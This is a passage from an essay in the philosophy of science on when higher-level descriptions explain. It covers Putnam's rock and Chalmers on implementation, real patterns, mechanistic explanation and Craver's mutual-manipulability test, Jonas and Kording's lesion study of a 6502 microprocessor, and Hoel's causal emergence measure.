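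Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. An automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have warmed up and might have entered a state outside all seven sets, so it is false that "a" reliably leads to "b". The automaton may also have states that it does not visit on this run. If C is one of them and the rule has C leading to D, something in the rock must correspond to C and lead to whatever corresponds to D. Putnam's construction does not provide this.

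Chalmers concedes that these conditions are easy to meet for automata without inputs. An object needs only a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set. Successive clock readings at one dial setting stand for the states on the actual run, and other dial settings supply states the run does not reach. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

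Inputs make the test harder. The box described earlier has one button, and its lamp changes at every press. If somebody presses the button once a minute, the lamp will match the rock's "a" and "b". If she misses a minute, the lamp stays as it is, but the rock still passes into the next set of states.

A trick can still satisfy the definition so far. Suppose the box contains the two-state machine A, with a roll of paper on which it marks every press. Dividing the number of marks by four leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which always matches the position machine B's wheel would have. A with its paper roll therefore implements B, although it has no wheel. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which a machine that always outputs zero, together with a dial and a record of its inputs, implements one that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

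Chalmers therefore describes the state of a complex automaton as a list of separate values, like the cells in the Game of Life. Each value must correspond to a different region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of values, including those that never occur. A trick like the paper roll would then require every region to record the previous state of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after a hundred steps, which is more than any real object could hold. Chalmers admits that his definition would still accept such an object if one existed, and that the definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

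Dennett's test suggests that these tricks fail because the list that matches the rock to the automaton already contains the automaton's whole course, so the rock adds nothing. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "implement" any program in the same way, if one matches each number to a step. Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system really has a pattern when a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in it. A short program can pick out gliders on a grid at any tick, but a program that interprets the rock needs a separate entry for every minute and doesn't work after 12:07.

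Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the steps of any one run of a program, which is a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He concludes that no functional account can explain feelings. This has some force, because it would be odd if what a creature feels now depended on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. But it does not support the view that the choice of description is arbitrary. A description of how a system works has to cover such circumstances, because people use it to predict what the system would do in them.

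Under Chalmers's conditions, a system can still have more than one description. Oron Shagrir argues that a system can implement several automata at once, and that existing theories of implementation do not rule this out. Chalmers agrees that most systems implement more than one, but says each description is still objectively true or false. The freedom to choose a mapping causes trouble again when researchers try to match simple models to neural networks.

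### Ladyman and Ross

A compression test shows that data contain some pattern, but it gives little help in deciding which patterns count as real. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross added two requirements in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. As Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability*, a real pattern must be *projectible*, which roughly means that it can be used to calculate unobserved cases. It must also not be redundant, meaning that a description of the world would be incomplete without it.

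The requirement that a pattern be projectible rules out the rock, because its mapping covers only seven particular minutes. Body temperature easily meets the requirement. Useless questions about organisms, such as whether the left hand contains an odd number of molecules, do not, because knowing the answer at one moment does not help us predict it at the next.

The requirement about redundancy turned out to be hard to state. Suñé and Martínez consider a dataset made of a random 600-megabyte string written out twice. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern, since they occur twice. Adding 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to them produces a string that should not count as a real pattern. But the padded string satisfies Ladyman and Ross's definition, because it still carries information about the dataset and no shorter string can reproduce the dataset by itself. Suñé and Martínez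 propose that a pattern is dispensable if some simpler pattern already provides all the information it carries about the data. This criterion excludes the padded string. It would probably keep both interpretations of Ella, as long as each is sometimes right where the other is wrong.

Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that one can still cheat by making up the data, since any random string becomes a real pattern in a dataset that contains two copies of it. Ladyman offers a partial remedy in *Patterns All The Way Up*, where he argues that real objects can be detected by more than one kind of measurement. Scientists accepted atoms, for example, after several independent methods gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of a substance. He therefore thinks the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading model for science. Its bottom level is known in advance, and the state of the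 grid is the only evidence that a glider exists, whereas temperature affects many things besides thermometers.

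## What a mechanistic explanation is, and how it is tested

Body temperature counts as a real pattern, but knowing this does not explain how people stay near 37 degrees. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers thought that explaining something meant deriving it from a law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, pointed out that biologists seldom do this. Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched for journal articles with "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title and found 302, but they found none with "law" and "protein synthesis". Even if a law limited how much of the energy-carrying molecule ATP a cell can make from a given amount of oxygen, biologists would still want to know why the law held, and they would usually answer by describing a mechanism.

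### Parts, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, gave one of the standard definitions: mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do, such as pushing, bending or bonding. A list of parts leaves out the activities. Machamer and colleagues point out that penicillin makes pneumonia disappear by what it does, not just by being penicillin.

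Their main example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. One stretch of the channel is a corkscrew of protein with positive charges along it. When a spreading nerve impulse makes the inside less negative, the change repels these charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped stretches of protein then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium rushes in, and the inside of the cell becomes positive, peaking at about 50 millivolts. Each step produces the next. If biologists could not say how the turning of the corkscrew opens the pore, the explanation would have a gap.

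Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, for example, four chambers contract and relax, and four valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The timing matters as much as the parts. In ventricular fibrillation, the muscle fibres of the heart's main chambers still contract, but out of step, so the heart pumps almost no blood.

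The two definitions differ mainly in whether they mention a start and a finish. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that mentioning them makes people think of mechanisms as linear, although many mechanisms respond continuously to their surroundings. The regulation of body temperature, for example, is a loop that runs for as long as the person lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word "mechanism" rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions.

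### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Nerve endings in the skin respond to warmth and cold. Cells in the preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain, respond to the brain's own temperature. Signals from both places control shivering, sweating and the blood vessels in the skin. These responses change the body's temperature, which changes the signals.

This description mentions only a few of the body's parts, so we need a way to choose them. Machamer and colleagues describe experimenters who alter one part of a mechanism and watch how the whole changes. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver combined this with the reverse experiment. He counts a part as relevant to what a mechanism does if changing the part changes what the whole does, and getting the whole to do it changes the part.

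The preoptic area passes the test in both directions. Physiologists have put fine tubes into this part of a dog's brain and run warm or cold water through them. Warming it makes the dog pant, and its body temperature falls even though the rest of its body was not too hot. Cooling it makes the dog shiver, and its temperature rises. In the other direction, warming or cooling the whole animal changes how fast many of the cells in this area fire.

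Human goose bumps pass only half of the test. They appear when a person gets cold, but preventing them would hardly change her temperature, because human hair is too sparse to trap much air. In a cat, the same reflex fluffs up a thick coat, so it is part of the mechanism. The fat under a person's skin passes only the other half of the test. A thinner layer would let her cool faster, but an hour in a cold room does not change the layer. By Craver's test, the fat is therefore a background condition, like the walls of a heated house. Explaining why a thin swimmer gets cold first still requires mentioning the fat, so something that fails the test can be relevant to some explanations.

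Compensation can also mislead the test. Rats with damage to the preoptic area regulate their temperature poorly in the cold, but in experiments where they could switch on a heat lamp by pressing a lever, they pressed it often enough to stay near their normal temperature. Someone who measured only the rats' temperature in a cage with a lamp might conclude that the damaged area plays no part in regulating temperature. The experimenter has to measure shivering and lever-pressing as well.

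The second half of the test is also complicated, because nobody can act on the whole without acting on some of its parts. A cold room, for example, engages temperature regulation by cooling the skin. The test therefore shows which parts are working when the whole is working. It does not show that the body as a whole acts on its cells, and Craver did not claim that it does.

The results also depend on what the investigator wants to explain. Leg muscles are part of the mechanism of walking and, when they shiver, part of the mechanism that keeps the body warm. An investigator has to describe a phenomenon before looking for its mechanism, and she may start with a pattern-level description such as "stays within a degree of 37". Finding the mechanism can lead her to correct that description. During an infection, the body produces more prostaglandin E2, which acts on the preoptic area and makes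 the body maintain a higher temperature. A patient at 38 degrees may then shiver as if she were cold. Aspirin reduces the production of prostaglandins, so it lowers a fever but has little effect on a normal temperature. Someone who knew only that people stay near 37 degrees could not have predicted this.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

The parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves. A muscle shivers because its fibres contract, and a fibre contracts because protein filaments in it slide past one another after a nerve impulse arrives. The impulse depends on sodium channels, so a sodium channel is part of the mechanism of temperature regulation, several levels down. A part belongs to a level of the mechanism only if it helps to produce what the whole does. A freckle is part of the skin, but it is not part of this mechanism because it does not help to regulate temperature.

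Mechanists allow an explanation to stop above the smallest scale. Machamer and colleagues observe that each field stops at parts it considers unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, not the quantum mechanics of the bonds between atoms. A doctor treating hypothermia can usually stop at muscles and blood vessels. Similarly, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, allow the relevant components of a neural network to be circuits, or representations spread over many units, instead of single units.

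Lower-level explanations do not make higher-level ones unnecessary. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account, each level explains something different. The sodium channel helps explain how a nerve impulse starts, but explaining why shivering warms the whole body also requires knowing that blood carries heat away from the muscles. Machamer and colleagues add that one cannot properly understand the channel without knowing its role in the impulse and in signals between cells.

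Mechanists also leave out much of the detail at any one level. Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of a type of mechanism a *schema*. The schema "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" covers nearly every species without mentioning any particular gene. The schema for some viruses, "RNA makes protein", is equally abstract but applies to far fewer cases.

This makes Wiener's contrast narrower than it looks. He contrasted the pattern with a catalogue of molecules, which mechanists do not recommend either. His account of homeostasis, in which something detects a departure from the normal value and something else opposes it, is a mechanism schema. It specifies the roles the parts play and leaves open whether a nerve cell or a metal strip plays them. The engineers' description of a thermostat as a feedback controller with a dead band does the same. Both are pattern-level descriptions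 and, in outline, mechanistic explanations. "Stays near 37 degrees" is only a pattern-level description, because it mentions no parts, even by their roles.

The same schema can fit two mechanisms that work very differently. Machamer and colleagues point out that a biologist can write the schema for protein synthesis as a computer program. The running program is also an actual mechanism, but of a different kind, and it does not make protein.

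### What a model has to match

It is not always obvious whether the equations that describe a system also explain it. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) proposed that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations among them. A model that fails this requirement may summarise or predict the phenomenon, but it only redescribes it.

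The two-state automaton for the thermostat meets the requirement because its states correspond to a closed and an open contact, and temperature causes the change between them.

One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If people wag their two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. Let φ be how far apart in their cycles the matching muscles of the two hands are, with 0 degrees for mirror-image movement and 180 for parallel movement. In the model, φ changes at the rate −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ. If a and b are positive, mirror-image movement is always stable, but parallel movement is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. Speeding up is represented by a fall in b relative to a, so the model predicts the sudden switch, and also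 that the fingers will not switch back when they slow down.

The model is compact and predicts well, but φ describes the movement, and a and b do not stand for any particular muscle or nerve. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes what the fingers do without explaining it. This seems right if the question is why the change comes at different movement speeds in different people, since the model can represent that difference only by different values of a and b. Other philosophers think that some good explanations need no mechanism.

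A model can also meet the requirement later. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, used as an example the equations for the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In these equations, the membrane's capacity to let potassium through is proportional to n⁴, where n is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the voltage and its recent history. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements. They imagined four particles that all had to be in place before potassium could pass, but warned that a good fit did not show that the particles existed. The equations gave an impulse speed of 18.8 metres per second in a squid's giant nerve fibre, and the measured speed was 21.2.

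In Craver's view, the equations alone did not explain the impulse. Biologists later found that the potassium channel consists of four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, so n now has at least a rough counterpart in the cell. The equations and their predictions have not changed, but biologists can now also work out what should happen if a mutation damages one of the sensors.

Requiring a match with the mechanism does not mean that more detail is always better, as Craver and Kaplan argued in a later paper. Under a recent version of the requirement, the match need only hold at a suitable degree of abstraction. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) used this version in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* to judge whether language models explain human language. They concluded that current models can show how people might learn a language, but not how they actually do.

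### Sketches

Machamer and colleagues call a description of a mechanism with known gaps a *sketch*. They illustrate it with two diagrams of protein synthesis. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the protein formed, but it included nothing that could put the amino acids, the protein's building blocks, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included a way to order them, based on an idea of the physicist George Gamow. Watson proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, each fitting a different amino acid.

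Watson's proposal was intelligible, but it was not the real mechanism. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where proteins form, and biologists found that this RNA was much alike in species whose DNA was very different. It was therefore unlikely to have holes of enough different shapes to order the amino acids of so many different proteins. The order turned out to come from a separate messenger RNA, and small RNA molecules bring the amino acids to it. Biologists could tell from the gap in Zamecnik's sketch what kind of activity to look for, but Watson's proposal shows that a plausible way to fill such a gap can still be wrong.

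Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, extended the idea of a sketch to psychology. A functional analysis explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, as when psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Piccinini and Craver argue that such an analysis is a mechanism sketch that leaves out some of the structure. When researchers fill in what is missing, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post about the paper, Piccinini concluded that psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe the same mechanisms.

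If Piccinini and Craver are right, many explanations in cognitive science are unfinished. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers in the field often set out the computational tasks that lead from a stimulus to a response but leave out how the brain carries them out.

*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* contains the objection that functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation if what makes something a certain task does not depend on any mechanism. Marr's example of a cash register suggests that each side is partly right. The claim that the register adds the units first and then carries is a mechanism sketch, because it describes steps inside the register, and opening the register could show that it is false. But Marr's reason why a shop needs a machine that adds comes from what shoppers find fair, so nobody could complete that part of the explanation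 by examining the wheels.

### Repairing a radio

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of his own field in his 2002 essay *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* He imagined biologists who had never seen a circuit diagram trying to find out how a radio works. They would buy many identical radios, open them, and classify the parts by shape and colour. They would also remove parts one at a time or shoot the radios with metal particles, as Jonas and Kording (2017) recall in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, and see which damage caused which fault.

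In Lazebnik's story, one laboratory finds that a radio plays no music without a long extendable object, and names that object the most important component. Another laboratory finds that a different object is the really important one. The objects are antennas for different wavebands, and the laboratories argue until somebody discovers the switch that selects between the antennas. Each laboratory's result is correct for the switch setting it used.

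Lazebnik thought that these biologists could replace a visibly burnt part, but would be helpless if every part was present and undamaged and the radio had failed because an adjustable one was set to the wrong value. An engineer could find the fault because a circuit diagram gives the connections and values of the parts as well as their names. Lazebnik was therefore arguing against parts lists and for explanations that include organisation and quantities, which mechanists also ask for.

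### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The radio was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording carried out a similar test on a real design, the MOS 6502. This microprocessor was used in early home computers, and a close variant ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from 6502 chips, photographed them through a microscope and worked out how the 3,510 switching transistors were connected. Programmers had then used the wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as an animal's behaviour and the transistors as its nerve cells.

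Engineers already know how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds consists of simpler adders for single binary digits, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore check the results of standard neuroscience methods against how the processor was known to work.

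They first gave the wiring to an algorithm designed to find cell types in a brain. In the region around three registers, it found groups of transistors that had something in common, such as those that hold a stored value. But all the transistors are physically the same type, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global wiring. The result did not show how the processor computes. The wiring was still valuable, since nobody could have built the simulation without it.

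In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases the lesion made no difference to any game, and in 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need while it was starting, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The program in the cartridge makes the game Donkey Kong, and the same processor will run another game when somebody changes the cartridge.

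These lesions also show a limit of Craver's test. A transistor that is needed only for Donkey Kong, and that switches while the game runs, passes in both directions. The test correctly places it in the mechanism that runs the game, but doesn't show what the transistor contributes.

Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by its tuning, which is how its firing depends on some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared the switching rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five presented as examples have no direct role in setting it. Their switching rates probably varied between stages of the game, as did the brightness.

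Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the later activity of another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of these closely followed the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real and important, but knowing about them does not explain how the processor adds.

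Brains are noisy, can compensate for damage, and have cells with many more inputs than a transistor, all of which should make them harder to study than processors. But destroying a single cell in a worm or a fly sometimes has a clear effect on its behaviour, so lesions may be more informative in these animals. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from a processor requires care. They also used fairly simple versions of the methods, on a few seconds of three games with nobody playing. Still, the methods had complete and exact data on a device with only one type of part, and it is hard to see why they would work better on a brain, where the data are worse.

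The study gives no reason to doubt mechanistic explanation itself. The correct explanation, which the methods missed, was mechanistic: adders are made of gates, and gates are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could recognise the failure only because engineers already had that explanation. They suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the processor ran.

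Suppose that a program made the processor do nothing but add pairs of numbers, and that a lesion lost the carry from the lowest binary digit. The sum 2 + 5 would still be 7, but 3 + 5 would be 6. Every sum of two odd numbers would be too small by two, and all other sums would be correct. An experimenter could work out from these errors what the damaged part does, which she could not have learned from a game that failed to start. But she would think of running such a program only if she already suspected that the processor adds, and Jonas and Kording say that they too could have searched for adders if they had known that there were any.

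## Whether higher-level descriptions explain or only summarise

To a mechanist, "stays near 37 degrees" describes something that still needs an explanation. Other philosophers think a higher-level description can itself explain, sometimes better than an account of the parts. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in the 1970s. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through a one-inch square hole in a board but not through a round hole one inch across. The explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and that each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam imagined somebody who calculated every possible path of the peg's atoms and found that none led through the round hole. He thought this was a very bad explanation, if it was one at all, because it hid the fact that any rigid peg of that size would get stuck.

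Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, replied in 1999 that the calculation does explain why this peg got stuck, even if it includes more than most people want to know. Mechanists can also accept Putnam's short explanation as mechanistic, since it describes how one part, the board, blocks another, the peg. The example shows that an explanation can leave out atoms, which mechanists already allow.

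### Money and minds

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made a more general argument about the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. In his strict sense, reducing a law of economics to physics requires a physical kind to match each kind of thing the law mentions, and a physical law that connects those physical kinds. Gresham's law is that bad money drives out good, because people spend the worse coins and keep the better ones. It applies to monetary exchanges, which may use strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that fitted them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would have to include every form of money that people could have used. Fodor wrote that it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if this list picked out a physical kind.

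Fodor expected the same of psychology. Nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end by many means, and he borrowed Putnam's point that people can build equivalent automata out of practically anything. Philosophers call it *multiple realisation* when different mechanisms have the same higher-level organisation.

Multiple realisation can also count against a higher-level science. If the mechanisms have nothing in common, it is hard to see why one law should hold for all of them. Fodor later asked the question that Loewer (2009) took up in *Why is there anything except physics?* Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, argues that if psychological terms name multiply realised properties, no single science can cover everything that has them. Humans, apes, Martians and robots would each need their own psychology. A similar doubt arises about neural networks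 that solve the same task by different algorithms.

Some higher-level laws survive this doubt because one can derive them from the organisation alone. An engineer can work out whether a controller will overshoot from how strongly it corrects errors and how late its signals arrive. The calculation doesn't depend on the material, so it explains why a gun and a patient's hand can swing in the same way. Gresham's law likewise requires only that people prefer to keep the better money. Without such a derivation, a psychological law that holds for humans is weak evidence about Martians.

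### Causes no more specific than their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo defended higher-level causes in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo preferred to say the target's redness caused the peck, because "scarlet" is too specific when Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red too. A *proportional* cause is just specific enough to bring about the effect.

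This rule does not always favour the higher level. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be too general. When a thermostat hangs next to a heat register, the proportional cause of the furnace stopping is the warmth of the air at the thermostat, not the warmth of the room.

Yablo also made the stronger claim that the target's being scarlet did not cause Sophie to peck. This is harder to accept, because whether scarlet made a difference depends on the alternative. She would still have pecked at a crimson target, but not at a green one. Yablo hoped to treat minds in the same way, with a mental state related to a brain state as red is to scarlet. Sara Worley argues in *Determination and mental causation* (1997) that this relation does not hold on either of two common accounts of the mental. Even if she is right, one can still test whether a detail matters by changing it and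 seeing whether the effect changes.

### Explanations said to work without a mechanism

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that some explanations use a *minimal model*, a very simple model that behaves in one respect like many real systems whose details differ. One of their examples is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females.

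Suppose that 50 males and 100 females produce 300 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average six offspring and the females three. Parents who produce more sons than usual will therefore tend to have more grandchildren. If their offspring inherit the tendency, it will spread until males are no longer rare. University of Maryland's *Sex Ratio Allocation* gives the exact conclusion that parents should evolve to invest equally in the two sexes. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, there should be half as many sons. The argument does not depend on how a species determines sex or on what it eats.

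A mechanist can reply that Fisher's model explains the sex ratio only in populations that share certain causal features, such as random mating. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, so a mother gains little from extra sons and produces mostly daughters. Batterman and Rice think that listing shared features is not enough, because the list does not show why all the other differences between species are irrelevant. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, defends this view against several critics, using as his main example very different materials that behave alike near certain critical temperatures. But Fisher's argument seems to satisfy both sides. It uses only parentage, mating and inheritance, which are causal facts about the population, and so it shows why other details are irrelevant.

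Philippe Huneman proposed in 2010 that the shape of a network can explain something regardless of the mechanisms in it. In a food web of 100 species, for example, five species might have links to most of the others, while the remaining 95 have only a few links each. If a species dies out at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that it has few links, so the web will usually stay connected. If a disease kills one of the five, the damage may be much greater.

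Mechanists, including Craver, reply that a network's shape explains what happens only if its links stand for the right causal relations. A network linking species that appear on the same page of a field guide could have the same shape as a food web, but it would explain nothing about extinction. When the links stand for feeding, the shape is part of the mechanism's organisation. Huneman is still right that one can learn how the food web responds to random losses without knowing how any of the animals catches its food.

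### If the parts are enough, what can the pattern cause?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim put forward an argument that threatens higher-level causes of every kind, although his main concern was the mind. Suppose that a woman feels a pain and winces. The argument has four premises:

1. The pain depends on the state of her brain but is not identical with it, since a different brain state could have carried the same pain.
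2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The wince therefore has one, presumably the state of her brain.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, separate cause at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have killed him.
4. Winces are not regularly overdetermined in this way.

It follows that the pain did not cause the wince. Kim preferred to avoid this conclusion by giving up the first premise wherever possible and identifying each pain with the brain state that underlies it. If the argument works for pains, it seems to work for temperatures and prices as well, and only the most basic physical states would cause anything. Kim denied that the argument extends this far, but many philosophers think it does.

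In James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one variable causes another if an intervention that changes the first would, in some circumstances, change the second. Air at 19 degrees closes a thermostat's contact, and heating the air to 21 degrees opens it. Vast numbers of molecular arrangements would produce 19 degrees, and practically all of them would close the contact. The temperature therefore counts as a cause on Woodward's account.

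Kim's third premise also seems to require that the temperature make a difference while the molecules stay exactly as they are. No experiment could test this, because changing the temperature requires changing the state of the molecules. Likewise, to test whether the total on a supermarket bill affects what a customer can afford, nobody would change the total while keeping every price the same.

Michael Baumgartner pointed out that Woodward's original definition had the same problem, because it required an experimenter to hold other causes fixed, which would include the molecules. Woodward then changed the definition to exempt lower-level states that necessarily change with the higher-level one. The supermarket bill shows why some exemption of this kind is reasonable, though it may look like a convenient stipulation.

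Christian List and Peter Menzies took the reply further, arguing that if causes are what makes a difference, a higher-level cause can sometimes exclude a lower-level one. The contact would still have closed if a few of the molecules had been somewhere else, so their exact arrangement did not make the difference. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) identifies two problems with their account and proposes another version of proportionality that still allows the special sciences to have causes of their own.

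Someone who agrees with Kim may answer that a cause has to *produce* its effect, and that only the molecules push on the strip. Interventionists show that people can use temperature to predict and control what the contact does, not that temperature adds a push of its own. Prediction and control are usually what a scientist wants from a cause.

### Four states or two

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that a higher-level description can contain more causal information than a complete description of the parts, which he calls *causal emergence*. One example in *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves to each of those three with a probability of one third. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

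An experimenter could set the system to each of the four states equally often and record the next state each time. Hoel measures how much, on average, the next state reveals about the one that was set, and calls this quantity *effective information*. He sets the states instead of watching how often they occur because one thing can predict another without causing it. *A primer on causal emergence*, from Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which could predict air conditioner sales in July.

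Four equally probable settings give log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of uncertainty. If the next state is the fourth, the experimenter knows that she set the fourth. In the other three quarters of cases, she could have set any of the first three, so log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

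If we merge the first three states into one, called A, and call the fourth B, A always leads to A and B to B. If she sets A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the setting and the result removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel compares merging the states to using a code that prevents errors in a noisy channel. Sending twelve binary digits through the system takes six steps with a four-state code, and many of the digits will probably be wrong. With the two-state code it takes twelve steps, but every digit arrives correctly.

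But the experiment has changed along with the description. When the experimenter sets all four states equally often, the system starts in B a quarter of the time. When she sets A and B equally often, it starts in B half the time. To find out where the gain comes from, one has to calculate the information for both descriptions in both experiments:

| How often the system starts in B | Four states | Two states |
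|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When B is set half the time, each of the other three states is set a sixth of the time. In either experiment, the two descriptions give the same amount of information. Hoel's gain of 0.19 bits comes entirely from setting the fourth state more often, which an experimenter can do without merging any states.

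Aaronson, a computer scientist, made this criticism in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, using a similar system of eight states. Merging seven of the states raises the system's effective information from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. Aaronson called this gain a normalisation issue. Anybody who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to, so the exact state always predicts at least as well as the group when the distributions match. Hoel sent a five-page response, but Aaronson did not change his mind.

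Hoel had anticipated part of the objection in 2016, when he wrote that nature may itself act on a system in a regular way that suits a higher-level description. Aaronson answered that unknown influences could produce many other distributions. Hoel later added that nobody studying a light switch would weight its two positions by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to try both positions equally often, but it doesn't support comparing the result with that of a different experiment on the atoms.

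Effective information can also favour merging states that behave differently. In another of Hoel's examples, the preferred description merges seven states, although one of them never leads to state 7 and another leads there two sevenths of the time. The effect of an intervention on the merged state is therefore undefined until someone specifies how often to use each of the seven. Hoel's method uses them equally. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, which combines two types of cholesterol. If these affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on which type one raises.

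Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concludes that effective information supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence, which concerns what investigators can learn from interventions at different levels. This form is not a new kind of causal power, but it can still help someone decide where to intervene. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) separates the grouping of states, which acts on the probabilities of moving between them, from the calculation of effective information, which is the only step that uses interventions.

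### Hoel's revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledged the criticism of the uniform distribution and changed the measure. The new theory starts from sufficiency, which is how probable the effect is given the cause, and necessity, which is how improbable the effect is without the cause, and also uses more general versions of both, based on entropy. Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often, but reports gains even when the higher-level distribution is the lower-level one with its states merged.

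The four-state system shows where these gains come from. In the entropy version, Hoel's score equals the information the result gives about the setting, divided by the logarithm of the number of states. With B set a quarter of the time, the four-state description scores 0.81/2, or about 0.41, and the two-state description scores 0.81/1, or 0.81. The score doubles even though the experiment is the same and the information is 0.81 bits in both cases. The two-state description is more efficient because it leaves out distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

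Sufficiency gives a similar result. State 2 leads to state 1 with a probability of only one third, whereas group A leads to A with certainty. The improvement comes from asking which group the system will be in next instead of which exact state. Someone who knows the exact current state can answer that question too, because state 2 also leads to A with certainty.

The revision also lets several levels contribute, with each counting for whatever it adds to the score. The earlier theory picked out only the level with the most effective information, so it could exclude the lowest level. This reversed Kim's conclusion but was just as hard to accept. In the new theory, the lowest level of one eight-state system scores 0.66 and the higher levels add the remaining third. Higher levels add nothing if each state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to, so causal emergence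 requires either randomness or several causes with the same effect. Hoel leaves open whether a complete physics would contain either.

### A level that can predict itself

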